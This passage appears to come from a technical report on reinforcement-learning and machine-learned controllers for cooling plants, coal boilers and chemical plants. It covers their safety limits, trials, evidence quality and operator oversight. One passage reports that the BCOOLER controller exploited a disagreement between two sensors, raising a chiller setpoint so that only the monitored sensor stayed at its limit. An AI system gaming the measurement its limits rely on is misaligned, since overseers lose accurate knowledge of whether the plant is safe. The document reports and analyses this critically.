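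Gao told Sequoia Capital that a trial of his company's software at one of Merck's chiller plants saved 16%, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% for a recommender in a working data centre. But Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

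Even Gao thinks fixed rules are good enough for about 90% of a facility's controls, and describes using AI to decide how fast a valve opens as "a terrible application".

### BCOOLER and its two kinds of limit

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe BCOOLER, a recommender that ran the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, which makes the paper a useful guide to that system too. (Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but wants a clearer primary source before classing Google's system the same way, since it might be a form of predictive control.)

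The plants' existing controller followed a "sequence of operations", a rule-based program that switches machines on and off and chooses their setpoints. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics. Finding near-optimal rules for every mix of weather, heat load and equipment condition would take too long, so the rules are coarse.

BCOOLER proposed values for 12 settings every five minutes. At one of the sites, they had these ranges:

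| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature (a separate setpoint for each of three chillers) | 40–52 °F |
| Chillers running with their compressors | 0–3 |
| Chillers in free cooling, without compressors | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100 °F |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1–3 |
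| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 psi |

Condenser water carries heat from the chillers to the towers. In cold weather, the plant can use free cooling, which works without the chillers' compressors.

Engineers gave BCOOLER 59 limits on settings. A simple one might keep a chiller's setpoint at or below 42 °F. Another 24 rules limited measured outcomes, for example by requiring a particular water temperature to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) over the period ahead.

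Only the limits on settings came with a guarantee. A program can compare each setpoint with its limit before sending it, and discard it if it is too high. A limit on an outcome, such as the water temperature 15 minutes from now, holds only if the program predicts that outcome correctly. The temperature depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the settings of the past hour. Luo and colleagues permitted small violations of the outcome limits but found it very hard to get the people who ran the plants to specify penalties for them.

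Some outcome limits were complicated. One of them, with the symbols renamed and the calculation split into two steps, was:

$$s = a-(a-b)\,\frac{x-p}{q-p}$$

$$T \le \min\left(c,\ 3+\max\left(b,\ \min(a,\ s)\right)\right)$$

Here T is a measured temperature, and the other symbols stand for measurements and for values that the facility manager can change. The formula can be read as a limit that slides between two values. Suppose it falls from a = 50 °F, when the outdoor temperature x is p = 60 °F, to b = 42 °F, when x is q = 80 °F. On a 70 °F day, s is 50 − 8 × 0.5 = 46 °F. That lies between 42 and 50, so the inner minimum and maximum do not change it. Adding the tolerance of 3 gives 49 °F, and an overall cap of c = 52 °F has no effect. A facility manager might describe this as "colder water on hot days", but the formula written for a program is much harder to review at a glance than a fixed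 maximum.

### How BCOOLER chose its settings

BCOOLER applied much of its rule layer inside the recommender. The program generated many candidate combinations of settings, removed those that broke a limit and ranked the rest. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before passing it to the equipment.

Seven of the 12 settings are continuous and five are whole numbers. With four values for each continuous setting, the ranges in the table allow about 7 million combinations, consistent with Luo and colleagues' estimate of on the order of 10 million. BCOOLER had one minute to decide. It applied the limits on settings as it built each combination, so it could drop forbidden ones early. It concentrated on values near the current settings, included a few farther away, and capped the list at about 100,000 candidates.

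Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and the 24 outcomes subject to limits over the next 15 minutes. They predicted the highest value in that period for an upper limit and the lowest for a lower limit. The networks had the same structure, but each started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the records and to differ for rare ones, so BCOOLER used the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty.

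For an upper limit u, a candidate survived only if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α was set to 1. Suppose the limit on the supply-water temperature is 45 °F. For candidate A, five networks predict a peak of 44.2 °F and five predict 44.8 °F. The average is 44.5 °F and the standard deviation 0.3, so the sum is 44.8 °F and A passes. For candidate B, five networks predict 43.8 °F and five predict 45.2 °F. The average is again 44.5 °F, but the standard deviation is 0.7. The sum is 45.2 °F, and BCOOLER rejects B even though its average prediction is within the limit.

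BCOOLER also added the standard deviation to each surviving candidate's predicted energy use, then normally chose the lowest total. With a third candidate, the comparison might look like this:

| Candidate | Temperature, μ + σ (°F) | Limit test | Power, μ + σ (kW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.5 + 0.3 = 44.8 | Passes | 410 + 10 = 420 | Chosen |
| B | 44.5 + 0.7 = 45.2 | Fails | 380 + 10 = 390 | Rejected |
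| C | 44.0 + 0.4 = 44.4 | Passes | 400 + 30 = 430 | Not chosen |

B would probably use the least power, but BCOOLER never ranks it. C has a lower average predicted power than A but ranks below it because the networks' predictions for C vary more. In the real system, a candidate had to pass the test for all 24 outcomes.

BCOOLER experimented in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. It chose these experiments from the same filtered list as its other actions, so it tried unfamiliar settings only where its networks predicted that the plant would stay within the limits. The choice was random but favoured candidates whose energy use looked low or uncertain. Engineers retrained the networks every day with the new data.

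One standard deviation is a modest margin. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that spread, a candidate that only just passed would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The networks can also all make the same error, because they are trained on the same records. If the supply-water sensor reads 2 °F low, all ten networks will probably predict its low readings accurately, and the standard deviation will be small despite the error.

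BCOOLER exploited a disagreement between two sensors. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, to which the 45 °F limit applied, so the main sensor read 43 °F when the chiller held its setpoint of 45 °F. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47 °F, which brought the main reading up to 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the building was receiving water at 47 °F, and the main sensor would not have shown that this exceeded the limit.

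### The three-month trials

BCOOLER and the old controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months, so both faced a similar mix of weather and demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover, because the plant still reflected the previous controller's choices. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and heat load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it. For example, if BCOOLER saved 10% in cool, low-load hours and 5% in hot, high-load hours, and the cool hours made up 60% of the time, the overall saving would be 8%.

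BCOOLER saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. According to Rawat, the 9% was at the campus and the 13% at the mixed-use building. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the comparison is better because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season. The old controller was also a strong baseline, because engineers had tuned it while preparing the sites.

The savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days, machines run near full capacity, which leaves fewer choices to optimise. Part of the saving came from making colder condenser water. The old controller kept the water at a fixed temperature, while BCOOLER usually set a lower one, so the towers used more power and the chillers used less.

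At one site, the savings grew during the trial, which ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021 with a pause in August. More training data, software fixes made during that time, or cooler autumn weather could explain the increase. The engineers had no time to switch off individual features and measure the effect, so they don't know how much each part of the design contributed. Rawat points out that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting deployment.

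BCOOLER met the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller. Some of the limits were too tight for either controller to meet, so a violation in the trial records could mean either that the plant was running badly or that someone had set the limit wrong. The trials support the claim that BCOOLER saved energy without noticeably worse compliance, but they do not show how either controller would have behaved in a rare, dangerous situation.

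### When the limits were wrong

Before the trials, DeepMind's engineers worked with Trane and the facility managers to write down every limit they could think of. A facility manager can look at a plant and tell whether something is wrong, but none had ever needed to produce a complete, mathematically exact list of limits. The limits interacted in ways nobody had expected.

Sometimes the rules left no permitted action. Suppose one rule requires at least 1,500 gallons of condenser water per minute for every running chiller, and another allows the flow to change by at most 500 gallons per minute in one step. Two chillers are running with a flow of 3,600 gallons per minute, and the plant needs a third. Three chillers require 4,500, but the flow can rise only to 4,100, so the two rules together block the third chiller, although each is sensible. If a further rule requires the third chiller to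 start immediately, no candidate action can satisfy all three rules.

This kind of failure was easy to notice because BCOOLER produced no recommendation. The engineers traced the rounds of filtering to find the conflicting limits, then worked with Trane to decide which were necessary.

Other limits were stricter than how the old controller ran the plant. BCOOLER still produced recommendations, so nothing appeared to be broken. The engineers found these limits by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. The limits probably blocked these actions unnecessarily, since the plant had already been running that way, and the engineers worked with Trane to relax them.

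The comparison works only for actions that the old controller takes. It doesn't show when a limit excludes a better setting that neither controller has ever used. It also doesn't reveal a missing rule, at least until BCOOLER does something alarming. The old controller's habits can also be bad, so a mismatch is a reason to ask Trane about a limit but not enough to justify relaxing it.

Data problems could also make a correct limit useless. When Luo and colleagues reviewed the plants' data, they found sensors that had stuck or jumped, and some that reported in different units from the limits. For example, if the upper limit is 45 °F but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 15 °C (59 °F) is far too warm but passes the check because 15 is less than 45. The engineers made a checklist of such faults at the first site, which made the review at the second much quicker.

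### A written rule for the number of chillers

The engineers let the networks make only some of the choices. A chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, to avoid wear, so before switching one off, BCOOLER needed to predict whether the remaining chillers could handle the load for the next two hours. The networks predicted 15 minutes ahead, which was enough for most other settings because they needed only 5 to 15 minutes of foresight.

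If one chiller is enough at 9 o'clock but the building will need two by 10.30, a model that predicts 15 minutes ahead might switch the second chiller off at 9 and then be unable to restart it until 11. The engineers avoided this by writing rules for the number of chillers, based on what experts considered safe and on the plant's records. In mild weather, for example, two chillers used more energy than one at a heat load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons. The rules determined the number of chillers, and the networks then determined the remaining settings.

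Here the engineers' rules chose the action, as in an expert system. This was manageable because there was only one decision, with few possible answers. The rules may have missed some savings, since a model that planned further ahead might have found a better schedule. The engineers left the order in which chillers took turns out of the experiment because it changed only every few weeks.

Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) later tried a learned alternative in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They used several programs, each controlling a group of settings that change at a similar pace. In a simulated plant, this arrangement used less energy than existing baselines and kept the chillers within safe bounds.

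### Testing the model against engineers' expectations

BCOOLER's networks initially had a serious fault that ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal. Most of the training data came from the old controller, whose fixed rules had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use in those records well from the weather and the heat load while ignoring the settings. Such a network is useless for choosing between one chiller and two, because it predicts the same energy use for both.

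To detect this, the engineers wrote down a few dozen relationships that the model should reproduce, such as the effect of running too many chillers at low load. They got these from experts and checked them against the plants' records. Each test started with a real situation and changed only one setting. One test started with the chillers at 42 °F, moved the setpoint up or down by 0.5 °F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one.

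As the number of tests grew, the engineers combined them into a single score. For each relationship, they averaged the gap between the predicted and expected change, then divided it by a typical size for that relationship so that relationships measured in kilowatts and in degrees counted equally. The score was the average of these results over all relationships, and lower was better. Suppose a higher setpoint should save 4 kW and the typical size is 8 kW. A model that ignores the setpoint predicts no change and scores 4/8, or 0.5, on this test. A model that predicts a saving of 3 kW scores 1/8, or 0.125.

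This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To improve the score, the engineers cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and let each group of predictions use only the relevant ones. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which they accepted to get a model that responded to the settings.

The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although the pumps use a lot of power. The engineers solved this by training only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, which was more varied, and discarding about ten times as much data from the old controller. The data from the plant's safest operation was therefore the least useful for learning what its settings do. The more varied data came from experiments on a working plant, which the engineers could run only because limits were already in place.

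Engineers can also build such relationships into the model instead of testing for them afterwards. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes constraints that let a predicted quantity move in only one direction. More coolant flow, for example, can never reduce the predicted cooling power. These constraints guarantee the direction of an effect but not its size, while BCOOLER's tests measured both but couldn't guarantee them. Both methods depend on the engineers being right about the relationships. If a plant behaves in a way they didn't expect, a model that has learned this will score worse than one that hasn't, so the check against plant records was important.

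### Returning to the old controller

The old controller ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations at any time, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch to enable them. The plant returned to the old controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. Either DeepMind or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

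The tolerance matters because nothing guaranteed that the plant would stay within its outcome limits. With no tolerance, a brief reading of 45.1 °F against a limit of 45 °F would end the session, while a very wide tolerance could let the plant stay outside its limits for hours. Luo and colleagues do not give the tolerance values they used.

After someone switched BCOOLER off by hand, it could not resume until Trane flipped the switch again. Some running time was lost, but people had a chance to look for the cause. The system could fill a short gap in a sensor's readings with recent values, and automatic checks caught many other data faults. Engineers found some of the remaining faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or by investigating why the plant had returned to its old controller.

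## Advisory systems at coal power stations and a chemical plant

At four Chinese coal power stations and in the plants of a German chemical company, a machine-learned recommender runs in advisory mode. A person working within the plant's existing rules makes the final check on each recommendation, whereas BCOOLER's settings went to the chillers automatically.

### Learning to run a boiler from old records

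*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender for coal-fired boilers. Mills grind the coal to powder, and fans blow it into the furnace with air through 20 to 48 openings. Operators adjust the air at each opening so that the flames form one large fireball in the centre. Too little air leaves coal unburned, while too much carries heat up the chimney. Furnace pressure must also stay below the pressure outside, or flames and gas can escape.

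Most modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94%, but the small remaining gains are still worth having. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% improvement on a 600-megawatt (MW) unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

Nobody would let a program learn by trial and error on a working boiler, and Zhan and colleagues considered an accurate physical simulator impossible to build. DeepThermal therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from stored records. The engineers took one to two years of data from each station and left out older records, because equipment wears and changes. They condensed the data from more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls into 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 settings. At one row every 20 to 30 seconds, the dataset typically had 1 to 2 million rows.

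Like any model trained on records, DeepThermal makes unreliable predictions about settings the operators never used. If a prediction is too favourable, training will steer the policy towards that setting. Testing the setting would reveal the error, but offline training does not include such tests. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to what the operators did, which also limits how much it can improve on them.

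### Filtering the simulated data

To go somewhat beyond the operators' habits, Zhan and colleagues trained a simulator on the same records. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier time steps. They built engineers' knowledge of the order of the process into the network's structure by dividing it into three blocks, for grinding, burning and steam, with each block passing its results to the next.

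The simulator's mean absolute error was 0.00155, against 0.025 for the best of the four standard methods it was compared with. (Most of the root-mean-square errors in the same table are smaller than the mean absolute errors, which is impossible for one set of predictions, so the table probably gives mean squared errors instead.) But the simulator was built to explore settings the operators never used, and a small error on normal operation is weak evidence that it predicts those settings well.

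The training program therefore screens each simulated step twice. The first screen makes small random changes to the inputs and discards the step if the prediction changes too much. The engineers set the threshold by applying the same measure to the real records. For example, they can have the program keep a simulated step only if it is less sensitive than the most sensitive 30% of recorded steps.

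The second screen uses another network to estimate how common a combination of measurements and settings is in the records. The program uses common combinations unchanged. It keeps rare ones too, but reduces their reward:

$$\hat r=\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,\max(0,\;l_p-p)}$$

Here r is the simulated reward, p the estimated commonness of a combination, l_p the threshold below which a combination counts as rare, and κ the severity of the penalty. With κ = 5, the value Zhan and colleagues used in benchmark tests, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.6 for a combination 0.1 below the threshold and to 0.3 for one 0.4 below it. A rare combination can still be chosen, but only if its simulated reward is much higher than those of the common ones.

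Someone has to choose these thresholds. In benchmark tests with simulated robots, tolerant thresholds worked better when the training data were varied and the simulator was good, and worse when the simulator was poor. Engineers don't know how good a boiler simulator is in conditions outside the records, so they can't be sure whether tolerant thresholds would work better or worse there.

Both screens act on simulated data during training. They make a bad recommendation less likely, but they do not check the numbers shown to the operator during live operation, which a rule layer would do.

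### Safety limits as training costs

DeepThermal's reward is 80% combustion efficiency and 20% reduction in nitrogen oxides (NOx), a pollutant. The limits on load, furnace pressure and temperatures enter separately, as costs. Each breach produces a positive number, and the program adds these numbers up with weights that experts chose:

$$\tilde c=\sum_i \alpha_i c_i$$

Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward R among those whose expected total cost C is at most a threshold l. The program subtracts λ(C − l) from the policy's score, where λ sets the weight given to breaking limits. It raises λ while the cost is above the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below. It continues adjusting λ until the policy's expected cost is just within the threshold.

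That is very different from a written rule that blocks a setting. An average over many runs can hide a serious breach, as it did for the tank's temperature. Here the average also combines several limits. Suppose the threshold is 1. One policy lets the steam temperature go slightly past its limit in every run, at a cost of 1.2, and fails. Another breaks no limit in 99 runs out of 100, but in the remaining run the furnace pressure rises above its limit at a cost of 50. Its average cost is 0.5, so it passes.

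The sum also discounts the future. If each 30-second step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, a breach an hour away has 30% of the weight of a breach now. Experts could raise the weight on furnace pressure, but with any finite weight, a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum would still outweigh a breach.

Even a strict threshold would apply only to estimated costs. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper from the same group, describes serious problems in estimating costs when a policy goes outside the range of its data. Estimation is harder for well-run plants because their records contain few breaches to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses the extreme case, in which the records contain no unsafe examples, by also giving the training program a description of the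 constraint, which someone who knows the danger must still supply.

Zhan's group later criticised this kind of limit itself. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call a limit on expected cost unacceptable for safety-critical industry. Simply setting the threshold to zero does not solve the problem, because estimated costs are almost never exactly zero and hardly any policy would qualify. Instead, they train a network to estimate the worst moment ahead under the safest available policy:

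$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t} h(s_t)$$

The function h is positive when the plant breaks a limit and zero or negative otherwise. If the furnace pressure over the next few steps is 30 pascals below its limit, then 10 below, 5 above and 40 below, the worst value is +5, and the readings below the limit do not offset it. When V is zero or less, some policy can keep every limit, and the program seeks the highest reward among safe actions. If V is positive, no policy can keep them all, so the program only tries to keep the breach small. This was the only method to meet the safety criterion in every benchmark task. But the program also learns V from data, so an error in the estimate can still lead to a breach.

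*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still distinguishes a limit on expected cost from safety in every state. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends using costs during training and strict filters while the system runs. DeepThermal, as published, uses costs during training but has no automatic filter, so the operator and the plant's existing protections have to do the filtering.

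### Six short tests

Zhan and colleagues tested DeepThermal at all four stations and give detailed results for two, Nanning and Langfang. In each test the unit ran at a fixed load while an operator adjusted the controls as DeepThermal recommended. The tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes, except for one at Langfang that took about two hours. Efficiency gains are the difference, in percentage points, between the starting value and the highest value reached.

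| Station | Load | Largest efficiency gain | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 | Less unburned carbon in the ash, less oxygen in the exhaust gas, cooler exhaust |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 | As above |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 | As above |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 (93.34% to 93.99%) | Exhaust 136.7 to 128.1 °C, NOx down by about 10 mg/m³ |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 | Exhaust cooler by up to 9.8 °C |
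| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 (93% to 93.51%) | Carbon in the ash 0.56% to 0.38% |

A rise in boiler efficiency from 93.34% to 93.99% cuts the coal needed for the same heat by about 0.7%. The other measurements are consistent with an improvement of this size. By a common rule of thumb, efficiency rises about one percentage point for every 20 °C drop in exhaust temperature, so a drop of 8.6 °C would account for roughly 0.4 of the 0.65 points. This is more a plausibility check than independent confirmation, because engineers often calculate a boiler's efficiency from these same measurements.

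The way the gains were measured favours the recommender, because the highest of many readings will usually be above the first even if nothing has improved. If a boiler's efficiency fluctuated at random around a constant average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 12 independent readings in an hour would be about 0.33 points above the average, slightly more than the gain at 290 MW. Real fluctuations may be smaller or slower than this. Measuring efficiency for an hour at the same load without the recommender would have shown how large they are.

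Another possible explanation is that the coal changed during the test. Operators also probably watch the boiler more closely during a trial than on an ordinary shift, which could raise efficiency whatever the screen recommends. The BCOOLER trials dealt with most of these problems by alternating days for three months, and a power station could do the same by switching the screen on or off at random each shift for several weeks.

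The tests are even weaker evidence about safety. Zhan and colleagues state that DeepThermal kept operation safe at all four stations and passed acceptance checks by industry experts, but they don't report how many recommendations the operators rejected. If an operator ignored dangerous recommendations, the records would still show safe operation, even though the operator had prevented the harm. The six tests also totaled about eight hours, under steady load, when a boiler is easiest to run.

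The group has since published a much longer trial in a working data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours (about 83 days) of experiments that saved cooling energy without violating any safety or operating limit. This is far better evidence than an hour at each load. Still, if violations occur independently at a constant rate, seeing none in 2,000 hours rules out only rates above about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. That would be reassuring if a violation only made a server room slightly warm, but inadequate if it could cause a furnace explosion.

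### COMPAS and a million simulations

Evonik Oxeno, the part of the German company Evonik that makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, derived its training data from physics. Its COMPAS project has put models into live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. One use is distilling 1-butene, a raw material, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. Another is a reaction that joins butenes into larger molecules.

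Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points. Steam heats the bottom of a tall column, vapour rises, and the more volatile substances collect at the top. When the boiling points are close, the column has to evaporate and condense the mixture many times, which takes a lot of steam. Operators usually add extra steam as a margin, because the feed varies and a product below specification is hard to sell.

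*When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), an article in Evonik's company magazine, describes how the company built the models. Engineers first wrote a conventional simulation from physical equations and laboratory data, and validated it against the running plant. They then used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models to reproduce the results. A calculation that used to take hours now takes seconds. Evonik calls the fast models grey-box models because part of their content is known physics and part is learned.

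Simulation avoids DeepThermal's main difficulty because it can cover a feed the plant has never received. A million scenarios can cover every combination of ten values for each of six inputs, but with ten inputs they allow only about four values each, and the learned model has to fill the gaps. If the equations understate how much a fouled heat exchanger slows the column, every scenario will contain the same error.

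Since late 2024, a dashboard has shown the operators of the 1-butene column which settings should use the least energy while meeting the specification. The operators decide whether to apply them. Evonik's researchers published the method in Chemical Engineering & Technology on 14 October 2026. According to Chemical Processing's summary, they associate the dashboard with an average fall of 6% in daily steam use, with the product still within specification.

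This is also a before-and-after comparison, but an average of daily figures is much more convincing than the best reading in an hour. Evonik reports a fall of about 6% in specific steam consumption, meaning steam per unit of product, so a drop in the column's output would not by itself explain the saving. The main remaining doubts are that a change in the feed, or operators' closer attention to steam when energy was expensive, could explain part of it.

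Evonik also reports a cut of more than 8.8% in carbon dioxide emissions. If those emissions came only from the steam and the baselines were the same, the percentage cuts in steam and emissions should match, so the larger figure probably covers something more. The company hopes to eventually save 9 to 18%.

Some of the saving presumably comes from running with a smaller margin. If the specification is 99.0% purity and operators used to aim for 99.5%, a good prediction might let them aim for 99.2% and use less steam. If the prediction is wrong, the batch will probably need reprocessing. But a plant would be unwise to reduce the margin on a furnace pressure limit based on a learned model.

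### When a person enters each setting

The operator's delay matters more in a faster process. If the best settings change every four hours and the operator enters new ones after 15 minutes, the plant misses about 6% of the possible saving. If they change every half hour, the same delay misses half. A distillation column with a steady feed is closer to the first case, and a boiler that follows the grid's demand is closer to the second, which is another reason why tests at a fixed load may overstate DeepThermal's benefit.

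Checking and entering the recommended settings also takes time. If each one takes an operator 10 seconds, 40 take almost seven minutes, and by then the first few may be out of date. Google's operators asked for automation because of this kind of work. Zhan and colleagues made the work easier by matching DeepThermal's screens to the layout of each station's control system. The screens show each recommended value beneath the current one, coloured red or yellow if the two are far apart.

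An operator short of time will probably enter only the red values, but the policy proposed all 40 settings together. If the operator cuts the air to the burners without making the matching cut in coal, the furnace runs with too little air, a combination that nobody recommended. Clipping one of the tank's two setpoints also produced such a combination. The colours also show only how far a setting is from the policy's choice, so they mark the largest changes as the most needed, although these deserve the most suspicion.

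In return, the plant benefits from information that the operator has and the model lacks. At the power stations, staff type in the chemical properties of the coal because no sensor supplies them. Parts of the boiler are too hot to measure completely. An operator may know that a fan bearing has been running warm since morning, or that a crew is working near a valve, and can refuse a recommendation for that reason even though no written rule covers it.

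The operator has to notice the problem, though, which is hard to do from two columns of numbers. A proposal to close one air valve by 4% looks much like a proposal to close it by 6%. After several months of good advice, many people would stop checking closely. The experiments on human reliance covered later give some evidence of how often that happens.

A safety analysis should also not treat the operator's approval of a setting and response to a later alarm as independent protections. Someone who has just approved a setting is less able to judge the alarm that follows, and may take it for a harmless side effect of the change. Crediting the approval and the alarm response with a tenfold reduction in risk each would therefore overstate the protection the operator provides.

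Evonik is developing a way to transfer the models' results to its control systems automatically, and eventually aims for a self-optimising production network. Faster entry of the results could raise the 6% saving, but the plant would lose any benefit from operators rejecting or adjusting recommendations. If operators record why they override recommendations during the advisory period, each reason is a candidate for a written rule. Without such a record, the engineers would have to guess which rules the automatic version needs.

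Evonik and Imubit, a supplier of industrial AI, are piloting another learned recommender in advisory mode at a plant in Singapore (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). They are setting performance baselines during the pilot, and Evonik will decide on any further step only after reviewing the results under its own safety procedures.

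## Reinforcement learning in direct control of a chemical plant and a gas plant

A learned recommender ran in advisory mode for six months at a synthetic-rubber works in Yokkaichi, Japan, before it took direct control of two valves on a distillation column in January 2022. It uses FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the control-system supplier Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa has since installed several programs of the same kind at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Nearly all the public information about both cases comes from Yokogawa and its customers, who benefit from reporting success.

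The Yokkaichi model works at a lower level than BCOOLER, which mostly chose setpoints for basic control to hold. It sets valve openings directly, so no PID loop corrects its output before the valves move.

### A column that operators ran by hand

The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. Its column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Steam and waste heat from other processes heat the column. The waste heat is cheaper than the steam but varies.

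Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS Materials manager, at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Sakura said operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

These aims conflict. When the supply of waste heat changes, the liquid boils faster or slower and its level changes, which can make the butadiene less pure. Relying on steam would make the column steadier but more expensive to run. Rain or snow can also cool the column suddenly. One employee told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate both valves at once, so operators had to make one correction and then deal with its effect on the rest of the column.

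The plant already used PID control and MPC elsewhere. In a joint statement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) said that PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and that MPC and similar methods work poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in composition. Staff had tried to automate the valves with the existing systems and failed. The companies have not published details of those attempts, so outsiders can't judge whether a better process model would have been enough.

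The learning algorithm replaced people who adjusted the valves every 15 minutes. Any working automatic controller could have responded to a rainstorm sooner than they did, which affects how much credit the algorithm deserves. Sakura said the team chose a task that still needed frequent manual work and left alone the loops that PID and MPC already handled well.

### How FKDPP learns

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) gives the clearest published description, which covers KDPP, the method that FKDPP extends. It describes a test of KDPP on a training rig with three water tanks. A pump feeds the top tank, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the bottom one. The program had to hold the level in the bottom tank at 30% by moving a valve at the top, which affects that level only after a delay.

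Every two seconds, the program read the three levels, two flows and the valve position. It then changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points and received a reward:

$$R=0.1\times(30-|L-30|)$$

L is the level in the bottom tank as a percentage. The reward is 3 at the target, 1.5 at a level of 45% and zero when the tank is empty. The program looks for the policy π with the highest long-run value:

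$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{a,\,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,\tau^{a}_{ss'}\left(r^{a}_{ss'}+\gamma V^*(s')\right)$$

Here s is the current state, a is the valve move, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. τ is the probability that the move leads to s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The program is not given τ, so it has to learn from the moves it tries.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms need huge numbers of trials. KDPP needs fewer because it limits how far each update can change the policy. It measures the change in a given state with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

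$$D=\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

If the old policy gives each of the five moves a 20% chance, a new policy that always picks +1 has a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.61. A new policy that gives +1 a 40% chance and each other move a 15% chance has a divergence of about 0.10. Preferring the smaller change stops one lucky trial from overturning what the program learned before. The "kernel" in the name refers to a way of estimating the value of an unfamiliar state from its similarity to states the program has visited.

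The "factorial" part splits one large choice into several smaller ones. With five possible moves for each of ten valves, there are almost 10 million combinations, but only 50 individual moves to evaluate. Two valves have only 25 combinations, so the split matters much less for a task like Yokkaichi's than for a whole plant. Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested a related factorial method on a simulated chemical plant in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020). The method learned a stable policy without a given model and performed about as well as advanced model-based control.

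Training on the water rig took 30 trials of 200 steps each, or 6,000 valve moves, and lasted about four hours. The trained program brought the level to within 5% of the target in 82 seconds, while a PID controller overshot and took 208 seconds. But the program was less accurate, with an average level after settling of 31.4%, against 29.96% for PID. A lasting offset is one of the faults that Badgwell and Bartusiak look for in an industrial controller.

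The result also depended on how often the program read the instruments. With one reading per step, it never settled reliably, and it succeeded only after Takami and colleagues gave it four. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper on the same simulated chemical process, says that much of the time needed to set up such an algorithm goes into this kind of adjustment.

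Yokogawa's advertised figure of about 30 trials does not include the tuning that *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* describes. It also does not show how long each trial takes. In Chemical Processing's podcast interview *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan said a typical deployment takes one to two years. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months from its start in August 2020 to the end of the field test.

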